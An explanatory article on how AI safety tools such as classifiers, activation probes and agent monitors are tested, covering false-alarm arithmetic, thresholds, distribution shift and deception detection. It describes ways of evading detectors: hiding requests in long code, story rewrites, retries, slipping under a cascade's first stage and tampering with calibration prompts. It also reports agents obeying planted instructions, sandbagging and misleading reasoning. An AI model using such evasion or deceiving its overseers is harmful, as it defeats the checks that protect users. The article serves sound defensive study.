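# How AI safety tools are tested before use, and the trade-off against speed

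## What is an AI safety tool, and what does validating one mean?

An AI safety tool is any method for preventing, detecting or measuring harmful behaviour by an AI system or its users. Most of the systems concerned are large language models, programs that learn from very large collections of text and can answer questions, write code and, increasingly, carry out long tasks on a computer. A model that carries out tasks by running programs or sending messages is called an agent. The harm can start with a user who wants help with a cyberattack or a weapon, or with the model, which may, for instance, get round a restriction to finish a task.

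Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind run several tools at once because each one sometimes fails. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that drew on more than 100 experts, found no perfectly reliable combination of safeguards. Validating a tool means gathering evidence about how far people can trust it to do its job under the conditions in which they will use it. Those conditions cause most of the difficulty.

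### The main kinds of tool

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs or outputs into categories such as harmful and harmless. Anthropic built classifiers to keep its Claude models from helping people with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that scores an answer together with the question while the model is still writing, and blocks the rest of the answer if the score is too high.

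Running a second language model over every conversation is expensive, and activation probes are a cheap alternative. While a language model processes a prompt, it represents each fragment of text as a long list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers as input. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the activations of Google's Gemini models to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The simplest probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results for each fragment, and averages these sums over the whole prompt. Gemini has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no cost. The team put the cost at less than a ten-thousandth of that of a language model doing the same job.

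Monitors follow a system's activity and raise an alarm. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes one that reviews an agent's entire run, because steps that each look acceptable can add up to something no user would approve. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether the agent may continue. Some monitors also read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that this can work far better than watching actions and outputs alone. However, Bengio and colleagues point out that a model trained to produce harmless-looking reasoning can learn to mislead its readers.

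People use auditing and interpretability methods to learn what a model is like in general, beyond what it is doing at a given moment. An audit is a formal review of a model, or of the company behind it, by insiders or outsiders. Interpretability research tries to explain a model's outputs from its internal workings. Suppose an auditor suspects that a model is sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly, on tests of dangerous knowledge. Researchers have produced this behaviour in experiments. The auditor might search the model's activations for a pattern that appears only when it sandbags, but her interpretation of what she finds may be wrong. Bengio and colleagues warn that current interpretability techniques rest on large simplifying assumptions and can mislead people who use them carelessly.

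Training methods change the model. In adversarial training, developers attack a model with jailbreaks (prompts that trick it into ignoring its safety rules) and train it to refuse them. A less obvious example comes from OpenAI, whose models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs. The company trained one specifically to remember them and reports that this model stayed within its users' intentions for longer.

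Evaluations measure what a model can do or tends to do. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. In red-teaming, people or programs attack a system and record which attacks succeed. Companies use the results in release decisions. In 2025, several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

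### Measuring a detector on test data

Someone who says that a safety tool works may mean that it works on test data, that it works in use, or that its use reduces harm. These are separate claims, with less evidence for the second than the first and the least for the third.

Test data include ground truth, the correct answers that testers compare with a tool's output. For much of the Gemini work, cybersecurity experts supplied it by labelling prompts as attacks or as legitimate security questions. But *Between Rigor and Reality* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026), drawing on interviews with five developers of safety benchmarks, reports that it is hard to get raters to judge safety concepts consistently. Five interviews is a small sample, but the problem matters for every number below. If raters disagree about one example in ten, an error rate of 2% means little.

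Classifiers, probes and many monitors are detectors. They produce a score and raise an alarm when it passes a chosen threshold. The true positive rate is the share of harmful cases that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Lowering the threshold usually raises both rates and never lowers either, so someone has to decide how many more false alarms to accept in order to catch more attacks.

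Developers make this decision in different ways. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) tested many combinations of thresholds and chose the one that caught the most jailbreaks while keeping false positives under fixed caps. One cap limited additional false positives to half a percentage point on multi-turn queries from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Kramár and colleagues instead minimised a weighted sum of errors, with a weight of 50 for a false alarm on ordinary traffic, 5 for a missed attack, and 2 for a false alarm on a harmless question that resembles an attack. Those weights are a judgement about how much each error matters, and another company could reasonably choose different ones.

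Researchers often compare detectors using AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, because it doesn't require choosing a threshold. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a random harmful case above a random harmless one. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. AUROC does not depend on how common harmful cases are, which is convenient in laboratory tests but can mislead people about how a detector will perform in real use.

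### Rare harm and false alarms

What an operator wants to know is how many of the alarms are true. This share, the precision, depends on the two error measures and on the base rate π, the proportion of all cases that are harmful:

precision = (π × true positive rate) / (π × true positive rate + (1 − π) × false positive rate)

An example with invented round numbers shows how much π matters. A service handles 10 million conversations a day, of which 100 are harmful, and its detector catches 90% of the harmful ones. The detector therefore raises 90 true alarms a day, whatever its false positive rate.

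| False positive rate | False alarms a day | True alarms a day | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 100,000 | 90 | 0.09% |
| 0.1% | about 10,000 | 90 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | about 1,000 | 90 | 8% |
| 0.001% | about 100 | 90 | 47% |

Even a 1% false positive rate here produces more than a thousand false alarms for every true one. If the company blocked every flagged conversation, it would refuse 100,000 harmless ones each day. Sending them all to human reviewers instead would require a very large staff. At a rate of 0.01%, a team could plausibly review every alarm, though eleven of every twelve would still be false.

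Published detectors have this problem even at much higher base rates. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, studied detectors that look for agents under an attacker's control, typically because the agent has read a message or web page with planted instructions. One detector had an AUROC of 0.879, but with 2% of sessions under attack, it gave 12.2 false alerts for every true one. Changing only the share of innocent sessions that look suspicious moved precision between 3.9% and 11.7%. In the eleven earlier evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues audited, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples, and none varied that share, so the results don't show how the detectors would perform where attacks are rare. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for recognising unethical conduct before it happens, does correct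 for rarity, with an assumed base rate of 8%. Even at that rate, no model in the comparison both missed few cases and raised alarms that an operator could believe.

The precision a detector needs depends on what happens when it raises an alarm. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) argues that a bank guarding against fraud can call customers back before large transfers, even if many of those calls are needless, but that blocking routine calls on the same evidence would be intolerable. Engineers can also raise the base rate with a cascade, in which a detector that uses little compute passes suspicious cases to one that uses more. In the illustration above, a first stage with a 1% false positive rate would pass on about 100,000 conversations, 90 of them harmful. Harmful conversations would then be about ninety times as common in the second stage's input as in the raw traffic.

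### From test data to live traffic

Even a carefully chosen threshold can fail under distribution shift, which is a difference between the data on which people built or tested a tool and the data it receives in use. Kramár and colleagues found that their simplest probe, which averages over the prompt, missed 13.69% of attacks in short prompts. When they hid attack requests among very large amounts of computer code, it missed 99.13%, because the few lines that matter have little effect on an average over so much text. A redesigned probe that looks for the most suspicious short stretch of text missed 8.58% of the short attacks and 3.03% of the long ones, but it still missed 42.46% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories. A single true positive rate for a probe is therefore nearly meaningless without a description of the test set.

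A detector that works well on one benchmark can fail on another. One design in the study by Abbasi and colleagues reached an AUROC of 0.996 when they trained and tested it on different parts of the same benchmark. When they trained the detectors on one benchmark and tested them on another, none did better than chance. Evaluations of models can also miss failures. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained language models to sound warm and empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores barely changed.

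Live traffic also lacks ground truth about which queries are harmful. Anthropic ran its newer classifier system on real queries for a month from December 2025, recording its decisions without acting on them, a practice known as shadow running. The system flagged 0.05% of queries. Since nearly all queries are presumably harmless, that figure puts a rough ceiling on the false positive rate, but it doesn't show how many harmful queries the system missed. To look for misses, Cunningham and colleagues used red-teaming. In an estimated 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts, attackers found one serious weakness, but no single method that extracted detailed answers to all eight target questions. This is good evidence about what hired attackers with those targets can do, but weaker evidence about other attackers.

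### Whether a working tool reduces harm

A detector can perform well in use and still prevent little harm. The user it blocks may go to another company's model, or the harm may come by a route that the tool does not cover. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, makes the second point about evaluations in its 2025 essay *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*. It argues that testing before release is probably necessary, but does little to prevent the theft of a model and nothing to prevent misuse by staff who already have access to it.

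Measuring how much a tool reduces harm requires comparing what happens with and without it, which hardly anyone can do. Bengio and colleagues found limited evidence on how effective risk management practices are in the real world, partly because incident reporting and monitoring are lacking. Benchmarks do not make up for this lack of evidence. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) judges them an incomplete and unreliable basis for assessing safety in deployment, partly because they do not assign probabilities to real-world hazards.

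A developer with a promising tool must therefore choose between testing it further and deploying it now. More testing would improve the evidence, but it leaves people unprotected in the meantime, and some of the evidence can come only from use. Early deployment protects people sooner if the tool works, but risks false confidence if it does not. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, who may entrench ineffective measures if they act early and leave society exposed if they wait. The developer can compare the expected harm of deploying now with that of waiting, but the result depends heavily on what else the developer changes when the tool is deployed.

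### Switching a tool on and relying on it

Relying on a tool means removing another safeguard, or granting a permission, because the tool is in place. A developer can switch a tool on without doing either. In the earlier example of 100 harmful conversations a day, suppose an existing safeguard stops half, so 50 get through. The developer adds a detector that caught 90% in tests but catches only 20% in use because of distribution shift. If the two safeguards make their mistakes independently, 40 conversations now get through, which is worse than the tests suggested but better than 50. If the developer had instead trusted the test result and removed the old safeguard, it would have expected 10 conversations to get through, but the actual number would have been 80.

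The first decision needs evidence mainly about the burden a tool adds, above all false alarms. The second needs evidence about misses under real conditions, which is much harder to get. Testers also can't assume that tools fail independently, and two tools with the same blind spot add little to each other. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe and a separate classifier agreed less when scoring jailbreak attempts than two separate classifiers did, and that combining the probe with a classifier gave the stronger defence.

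People sometimes rely on a safety tool without announcing a decision to do so. In Anthropic's cascade, the probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the more compute-intensive classifier, so the probe alone screened the remaining 94.5%. Human reviewers can also come to rely on a tool through automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's output. And when a company releases a more capable model on the ground that its filters will stop misuse, it is relying on those filters to help justify the release. Some developers set out that justification in a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

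## How is a detector tested before it is switched on?

Before switching a detector on, developers want to know how many attacks it will miss and how many harmless requests it will flag. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe how they tested probes for Gemini in a case study meant for other developers. They report that the work informed the probes Google later deployed in user-facing versions of Gemini. They chose cyberattacks partly because they are hard to detect. A request to exploit a weakness in a program looks much like a request to find and fix it, and both look somewhat like ordinary coding questions.

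### Training the probe

A probe learns from labelled examples. The team used 3,175 of them, and all but 41 were short prompts. Gemini 2.5 Flash processed each prompt, and the team stored the activations from a layer halfway through the model. The probe combines those activations into a score s, which a standard function, σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^−s), turns into a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the probe's weights to reduce the total of this loss over all the examples:

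loss = −[y × log σ(s) + (1 − y) × log(1 − σ(s))]

Here y is 1 for an attack and 0 for a harmless prompt. Training changes the detector's weights but not Gemini's. An attack scored 0.99 adds about 0.01 to the total, while one scored 0.01 adds about 4.6, so confident mistakes affect the weights most.

Training starts from random weights, and some starting points lead to better probes than others. The team trained each design 100 times and kept the version with the lowest error on a separate set of validation data. Typically this cut the error on the final test by only 0.3 percentage points. The choice of design mattered far more: a typical error was 6.4% for the simplest probe and 2.5% for the best design. (These errors are weighted averages in which false alarms on ordinary traffic count most.)

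### Keeping the final test separate

The team split its data into three parts, and no prompt appears in more than one part. Some kinds of prompt appear only in the final test.

| Kind of data | Training | Setting the threshold | Final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short ordinary prompts | yes | yes | yes |
| Short attacks | yes | yes | yes |
| Short harmless security questions | yes | no | yes |
| Multi-turn harmless security conversations | yes | no | yes |
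| Multi-turn attacks | yes | no | yes |
| Long ordinary prompts | no | no | yes |
| Long attacks | no | no | yes |
| Known jailbreaks | no | no | yes |
| Automated red teaming | no | no | yes |

The long ordinary prompts averaged more than 900,000 fragments of text, nearly all of it computer code. The team made long attacks by placing a harmful request before the code, after it, or just before the last block. They made the known jailbreaks by applying existing tricks, such as adding a particular string of characters, to the short attacks in the test set.

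For the automated red teaming, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each short attack as a story with the request hidden inside. Rewriting can make a request harmless, and a detector should not be faulted for ignoring a harmless request. An automated grader therefore compared Gemini's answer to the story with the answer that a version without safety training gave to the original request. The rewrite counted only if the answer to the story was at least as harmful.

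Test data can overlap with training data even when it contains no exact copies. The team first had 2,147 long attacks, but 1,711 of them contained a short request that was also in the training data. A probe could have caught those because it had already learned the request, so catching them would be weak evidence that it could catch new attacks. The team removed them and kept 436.

The threshold needs data separate from the test set for the same reason as the weights. Someone who tries every threshold on the test set and reports the best result has used the test answers to choose the detector, and an operator can't do that with attacks that haven't happened yet. Kramár and colleagues also set the threshold using ordinary prompts unrelated to coding, whereas the short ordinary prompts in their final test were all about coding. The test therefore measures how well a threshold chosen for one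 kind of traffic works on another.

The probe the team chose for further experiments flagged 0.7% of the short ordinary prompts and 1.23% of the long ones. The 1.23% figure is less reliable because it comes from about ten false alarms among only 812 prompts. Even 0.7% is high for a service that handles millions of conversations a day.

The people running the test made some choices after seeing results. In an early version, they gave a missed attack a weight of 1 when choosing thresholds, saw that the probes missed very large numbers of attacks, and raised the weight to 5. They published both sets of results. With a weight of 1, the selected design flagged only 0.21% of short ordinary prompts but missed 69.61% of the attacks rewritten as stories. With a weight of 5, it missed 42.46% of those attacks. The miss rate depends on how many false alarms the operator will accept, so the design has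 no single "true" miss rate.

### Why long prompts broke earlier probes

A long prompt can hide an attack from the simplest probe, which averages its scores over all the text. Suppose, using invented scores, that 200 fragments of harmful text score +5 each and the 900,000 fragments of code around them score −1 each. The average is −0.9987, and the code alone would average −1, so no sensible threshold separates the prompt containing the attack from the code alone.

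A more elaborate design, the attention probe, learns how much weight to give each fragment and takes a weighted average. This works well on short prompts, but in a very long one the harmless fragments can still outweigh the harmful ones because there are so many more of them.

The team's MultiMax design drops the average altogether. A small neural network first processes the activations of each fragment. Several "heads", each with its own learned weights, then score every fragment, and the probe keeps only the highest score from each head and adds these up:

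score = Σ over heads h of [max over fragments j of (v_h · y_j)]

Here y_j is the processed activations of fragment j, and v_h is the weights of head h. Adding harmless code cannot lower the maximum score, so it no longer hides the attack. But it can raise the maximum, because any one of a million harmless fragments could score high by chance, and this problem appears in the test results.

| Design | Long attacks missed | Long ordinary prompts flagged |
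|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.76% |
| Highest average over a short window (selected) | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.34% | 1.17% |

A MultiMax probe with twenty heads missed no long attacks, but it had an even higher false-alarm rate, flagging 82.14% of the long ordinary prompts. As a compromise, the selected probe takes a weighted average over each run of ten neighbouring fragments and keeps the highest average. This reduces the effect of one odd fragment, but a few suspicious lines together can still trigger an alarm.

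The last row of the table shows that developers can also solve the problem by training on long prompts. The team found that this cost 22 times as much, because the activations for these prompts do not fit in the memory of the chips that train the probe. A redesigned probe gets most of the benefit when trained only on short examples, which matters to a developer who expects to retrain often. But the redesign addresses a shift the team already knew about, and testing on long prompts cannot reveal a shift nobody has thought of.

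### Sending uncertain cases to a larger model

A language model asked to judge each prompt is more accurate than the probe on some of these tests, and much more expensive. Kramár and colleagues combined the two in a cascade with two thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂:

- if the probe's score is at or below τ₁, treat the prompt as harmless;
- if it is at or above τ₂, treat the prompt as an attack;
- if it is between the two, ask the language model and use its answer.

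With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the second stage, the cascade had a lower error than Flash alone at roughly one-fiftieth of the cost. The error was lower because the probe and Flash make different mistakes. Flash flagged 14.09% of the short harmless security questions, against 6.71% for the selected probe, but the probe missed about twice as many of the attacks rewritten as stories. Past a certain point, sending more prompts to Flash made the results worse, because its wrong answers replaced correct ones from the probe.

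These figures are uncertain. The paper gives the share of prompts sent to Flash at the best setting as about 8% in one place and about 3% in another, and many of the error bars overlap. The team also plotted the cost and error of the different settings on the test data, which it defends by arguing that only one quantity varied. The paper describes its best probes as better than language models, but in its main results table the selected probe has a higher combined error (2.64%) than Flash (2.04%). The safer reading is that the probe performs almost as well as Flash at a tiny fraction of the cost, and that the cascade probably does a little better than both.

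A cascade also has a weakness that its average error doesn't show. An attack that scores below τ₁ never reaches the language model, even if the model would easily have detected it. Attackers therefore only need to learn to evade the first detector. Running both detectors on every input takes more compute, but the second can then catch attacks that the first missed.

### Attackers who adapt

Every test so far used a fixed list of attacks, but a real attacker can watch what gets blocked and try something else. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of such adaptive attacks, and they cite recent arguments that doing so is extremely hard and perhaps impossible.

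Even without much adaptation, the results were uneven. The selected probe missed 2.41% of the known jailbreaks, but it missed 26.25% of the attacks spread over several messages and an even larger share of the stories. The stories are a fairly weak test, since Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote each one in a single attempt. The team also tried giving the attacking model ten turns and showing it which of its earlier attempts had failed. Surprisingly, this worked no better than ten fresh attempts. That may reflect the attacking model's limits more than the difficulty of the task, and a skilled person could well make better use of the feedback.

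An attacker can be dangerous just by making repeated fresh attempts. In the early experiments, about 20% of single attempts succeeded. If every attempt at every request had that chance, independently of the others, an attacker with ten attempts would succeed 1 − 0.8^10 = 89% of the time. The true figure would be lower because some requests are harder to disguise, but it would still be far above 20%. So the Gemini tests give Google good reason to switch the probe on, but much less reason to remove another safeguard.

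### Why a good AUROC does not justify an alarm

Kramár and colleagues evaluated their probes at a chosen threshold. Many other studies report AUROC, which averages over all thresholds, including many that no operator would use.

A hypothetical detector could score 92% of harmless cases below every harmful case and the other 8% above every harmful case. Its AUROC would be high, at 0.92, but it would catch nothing if the operator allowed at most 5% false alarms. To stay within that limit, the operator would have to set the threshold among the top-scoring harmless cases, above every harmful case.

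In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) tested probes on an agent built on Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The agent did office tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark in which some of the material the agent reads contains instructions planted by an attacker. After the agent read the planted text, a probe scored its activations to predict whether it would do what the attacker wanted. The agent attempted each case ten times because its outputs vary at random.

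One probe, which averaged activations over the agent's whole input, had an AUROC of 0.92 across individual attempts. Gao then set a threshold meant to keep false alarms to 5% of cases. The agent obeyed the attacker at least once in 38 cases, and the probe caught none of them. With a 10% limit on false alarms, it caught four. The probe Gao had named in advance as the main one caught two of the 38 at the 5% limit.

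Probes did better on other tasks. When combined with a text-based detector, a probe that recognised high-stakes requests had an AUROC of 0.957 and caught 64% of them at the 5% setting. A similar combination that predicted refusals had an AUROC of 0.935 and caught 72%. The tasks differ, so these results are not a ranking, but they show that detectors with similar AUROCs can catch very different shares of their targets, since the detector with an AUROC of 0.92 caught nothing. In one exploratory run, Gao trained a refusal probe to focus on low false positive rates. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% setting it caught more refusals and raised fewer false alarms.

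### Repeated checks add up

Part of the gap in the AgentDojo result arises because the AUROC compared single attempts, while the alarm limit applied to whole cases of ten attempts each. This difference matters for any monitor that checks an agent repeatedly, because the user cares whether the task gets interrupted at all.

Suppose each check of a harmless task has a probability p of raising a false alarm. It passes quietly with probability 1 − p. If the checks are independent, all n of them pass quietly with probability (1 − p)^n, so the probability of at least one false alarm is

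1 − (1 − p)^n

| Independent checks per task | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless tasks with a false alarm, if p = 5% | 5% | 22.6% | 40.1% | 64.2% |

A monitor whose false-alarm rate looks acceptable per check would interrupt two in five harmless tasks after ten checks. To keep the rate per task at 5%, the operator would need a rate of about 0.5% per check, which requires a much stricter threshold that will miss more attacks. A MultiMax probe has the same problem on a long prompt, because any fragment can raise the score.

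Real checks are rarely independent. If an unusual but harmless task triggers the monitor at its first step, it will probably do so again at the second. With ten checks that each have a 5% false alarm rate, the rate per task can be anywhere from 5%, if the checks always agree, to 50%, if their false alarms never coincide. An operator cannot work out where a system falls in that range from the rate per check alone, so Gao recommends measuring false alarms on whole tasks from the start.

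Gao's method takes the highest score among the harmless attempts in each case and sets the threshold on those maxima. This can greatly change how many harmful cases a detector catches. In a later reanalysis, a text-based detector used for comparison caught 5 of 14 harmful cases at the 5% setting with one attempt per case, but 2 of 38 with ten attempts per case. The ten attempts represent a system that may retry a task, so an operator whose agent runs each task only once should not expect the same numbers.

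### How many harmless cases a threshold needs

Testers choose a threshold from a limited sample. If the sample happens to contain no harmless cases with high scores, they will set the threshold too low and get more false alarms than they planned for. A larger sample makes this less likely.

Take a limit of 5% and suppose that the testers play safe by setting the threshold at the highest score in their sample of m harmless cases. The threshold is too low only if all m cases came from the lower-scoring 95% of harmless cases. Each case does so with probability 0.95, and if the cases are independent, all of them do so with probability 0.95^m. For 95% confidence this has to be at most 0.05:

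0.95^m ≤ 0.05, so m ≥ log 0.05 / log 0.95 = 58.4

The testers therefore need at least 59 cases, because with 58 the chance of bad luck is still just above 5%. The same calculation gives the minimum for other limits.

| Limit on false alarms | Harmless cases needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

The bottom rows matter for a large chatbot service, where even with a false positive rate of 0.1%, false alarms can far outnumber true ones. Google had 8,283 short ordinary prompts for setting its threshold, which would be enough to support a limit of 0.1% by this method, but not 0.01%.

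These minimums are enough to justify a threshold, but it may not be a useful one. A detector can miss most attacks if its threshold is set above every harmless case in the sample. A larger sample lets testers set a lower threshold with the same confidence. With a 5% limit, Gao could use the second-highest score as the threshold with 100 harmless cases, and the twelfth-highest with 372.

The cases also have to be independent, which is easy to get wrong with agents. In another test, an agent operated a customer-management website. The final test data contained 2,237 scored moments just before an action, but the data for setting the threshold contained only 23 independent harmless task types, fewer than the 29 needed even for a 10% limit. Gao's procedure therefore set no threshold. Someone who counted every step as a separate case would have set one without noticing the shortage.

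Finally, the cases in the sample have to resemble those in use. In the AgentDojo test, Gao had enough harmless cases to be 95% confident that the main probe would flag less than 10% of such cases. On the test tasks, it flagged 14 of 75, or 18.7%. If both sets of tasks had come from the same distribution, a result that bad would have happened less than 0.2% of the time. The likely explanation is distribution shift, this time between two sets of tasks from a single benchmark.

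These findings come from a small study by one author, and the AgentDojo results cover one kind of attack on one small model. The study had 38 harmful cases, fewer than the minimum of 40 Gao had set in advance. Catching none of them is also compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 8%, by the same reasoning that gives 59. So we can't tell from this study how often probes fail in this way. The arithmetic doesn't depend on the experiment, though, and it applies to companies' detectors as well as researchers'.

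### When the model underneath changes

Companies update their models often, and an update changes the activations that a probe takes as input, even if the probe stays the same.

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured how detectors perform when the model is updated but the detector is not. They trained simple probes to detect harmful prompts and set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless ones. Then they replaced the model with a later version and left the probe and threshold unchanged. They tested 16 updates of public models and repeated the test for two of those updates on a second data set, for a total of 18 comparisons.

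In ten of the 18, the false positive rate at least doubled. The worst case was the step from the original Mistral-7B to the version trained to follow instructions, where false alarms rose from 1.01% to 15.12% of harmless prompts. The AUROC barely changed, from 0.917 to 0.911. After an update from one instruction-following version of Mistral-7B to the next, the probe missed more harmful prompts instead. The share it caught fell from 73.8% to 36.5%, while the AUROC fell only from 0.978 to 0.973.

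AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't change if an update adds the same amount to every score, even though many harmless prompts move above the fixed threshold. If the scores follow a bell curve, a threshold that flags 1% of harmless prompts is about 2.3 standard deviations above their average score. An upward shift of 1.3 standard deviations raises the share flagged to about 15%. Shire and Kim found that the change in the average and spread of the harmless scores accounted for most of the damage they measured.

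Recomputing a probe's AUROC after an update will therefore miss the problem almost every time. Across many layers of the models in the first half of the study, this check caught 1.9% of the cases in which the false positive rate had doubled or halved. A better check is to run a stored set of harmless prompts through the new model and estimate the false positive rate from the average and spread of their scores. This caught 91.8% of those cases and correctly cleared 89.8% of the others. It needs no new labels, because the operator already knows the stored prompts are harmless.

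Shire and Kim used 1,000 of the same prompts to reset the threshold, and on average the false positive rate returned to within 2% of its target (0.98% to 1.02% for a target of 1%). The reset did not always fully restore detection. In the worst Mistral case, the probe caught 39.6% of harmful prompts before the update and 35.1% after the reset. The stored prompts also need protection from tampering. When the researchers replaced ten of the 1,000 with carefully chosen harmful ones, the reset raised the threshold so far that the probe caught less than 2% of harmful prompts.

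Harmless prompts can only measure false alarms. To find out whether an update has hurt detection, the operator needs labelled harmful prompts, preferably ones outsiders have never seen. Shire and Kim simulated an attacker who controls the update and wants the probe to miss one category of harm. For one of three categories, three of five attempts succeeded without triggering either of the two checks. A small set of labelled harmful prompts revealed the attack each time, although the researchers added that check only after seeing the attack succeed.

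The study used open models with up to 9 billion parameters, so it is uncertain how much of this carries over to the largest models. The worst results also came mostly from turning a raw text predictor into a chatbot, a bigger change than most updates to a finished product. Among the nine updates to later stages of training or newer chatbot versions, only three caused a doubling or halving. But the two groups also differed in how the researchers formatted the prompts, so the kind of update may not explain the difference. Shire and Kim make no claim about any company's deployed probes, and a company that retrains its probe with every release would avoid the problem. Their results still give a strong reason to retest a probe after an update, since the check takes little effort and a failure can be large.

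### Noticing drift in use

An operator knows when a model update arrives but gets no notice when users or attackers change their behavior. Their requests also arrive without labels. Methods for detecting this drift track changes in something the operator can measure.

In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, Sandoval and Topcu (2026) tried one such method on Llama-Guard-3, an open model that classifies conversations as safe or unsafe. They trained one small probe on the classifier's activations to estimate how likely a "safe" verdict was to have missed harm, and another to estimate how likely an "unsafe" verdict was to have blocked something harmless. The system counts how often the estimated risk of error is high and raises an alarm if the count stays above its normal level.

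The researchers simulated ten campaigns, ten times each. Each campaign used a category of harm absent from the probes' training data. Every run began with 2,000 ordinary items, and the campaign's share of traffic then rose steadily from zero to 30% over the next 19,000. The system detected the campaign in every run, typically when it made up 11.5% of traffic. By then, roughly 400 of the campaign's items would have arrived. In 90 runs with no campaign, the system raised 14 false alarms.

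A simpler method, a standard statistical test for whether the distribution of scores has changed, did about as well. It also detected all 100 campaign runs, typically at a share of 13.4%, and raised no false alarms in the 90 clean runs. The more elaborate method is more useful after an alarm, when the operator labels a few hundred recent items and uses them to update the small probes, leaving the classifier unchanged. This restored performance to roughly its earlier level in 79 of 100 simulated episodes, using a median of 600 labels. The remaining episodes needed more labels or a retrained classifier.

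The campaigns were much larger than the harm many operators worry about. In the earlier example of 100 harmful conversations among 10 million, harm makes up 0.001% of traffic. It could increase a hundredfold and still be far below the level either method detected. These methods may help detect a large surge in new misuse, but the experiment gives no reason to expect them to detect a few capable attackers. Sandoval and Topcu also point out that they simulated all the drift, and that nobody has yet tested the method on drift in live use.

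Repairs can make later drift harder to notice, because after each one the system treats the traffic it has just adapted to as normal. In tests that ran several campaigns one after another, two of the five sequences ended with a campaign that set off no alarm. Without an alarm, nobody labels any items, so the operator cannot tell whether that campaign was harmless or the monitor missed it.

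## How can a tool be checked when the right answer is unknown?

A security expert can judge with fair confidence whether a prompt asks for help with an attack, but nobody can judge as confidently from a model's answer whether the model was trying to deceive someone. A false statement can come from a mistake, a habit from training or a plan to mislead, and the words may be identical in each case. Similarly, an auditor who searches for a hidden aim and finds nothing can't tell whether the model has no such aim or her tools missed it.

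Without labels, a developer can't calculate a true positive rate, a false positive rate or an AUROC. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind argue that the lack of trustworthy examples is the main obstacle to progress on detecting deception. They define strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone in order to bring about some outcome. This definition would cover a model that does badly on a test because it has reasoned that a low score will get it released, but not one that is simply wrong.

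### Why staged lies make poor test cases

Researchers have found it hard to get ordinary chatbots to deceive, so they usually stage the deception. They train a model to give false answers, tell it to lie, or put it in a story in which lying would help.

A model trained to give wrong answers may learn only a reflex, without considering what the user believes. Smith and colleagues compare this with a dog that has learned to whine at the door because whining gets it into the garden. The owner forms a false belief about what the dog needs, but the dog may have no idea what the owner believes. A poker player who bluffs, by contrast, thinks about her opponent's beliefs and would bet differently if she expected him to call. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to give wrong answers whenever the user's name was Alice. That model is probably more like the dog, so a detector that works on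 it may have learned to recognise something unrelated to strategic deception.

To tell a reflex from a plan, a researcher has to change the situation and see whether the model's behaviour changes as it would if the model were planning. This requires some idea of what the model believes and wants. Smith and colleagues treat a system as believing something to the extent that assuming so helps to predict its behaviour. If researchers know any two of the three (an agent's beliefs, its desires and its actions), they can often work out the third. They can usually guess that an animal wants food or safety, so they can infer its beliefs from its actions. With a language model, they are unsure of both its beliefs and its desires.

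Role-play can also make the labels unreliable. MASK, a benchmark of model honesty, includes a scenario in which the model is a secret service agent and the President asks whether a secure facility has been breached. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered that everything was secure. That contradicts the facts in its instructions, so MASK's rules would count the answer as dishonest. But Gemini also described its own rigid posture and steady voice, so it may have been writing fiction rather than trying to deceive anyone. When Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether such prompts were likely to occur in real use, all but one rated most parts of MASK much less plausible than prompts from real applications. The researchers note that asking the question may have led the models to rate the prompts as less plausible.

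A model can also give a false answer without deceiving anyone. In an early version of another data set, the user asks a multiple-choice question about viruses, says that the correct answer will help to build a biological weapon, and demands a single-letter answer. A wrong letter counts as deception. Gemma 3, an open model from Google, often gave a wrong letter but then said that it was deliberately obstructing the user, which a model trying to deceive the user would presumably not disclose.

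Prompts can change what a model appears to believe. When the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, they found it very hard to convince it otherwise. After the MASK prompts, by contrast, telling the model it could stop role-playing almost always got it to state its real identity again. So when Gemini claims to be Qwen, it may be misinformed rather than lying, in which case a lie detector should not flag the claim.

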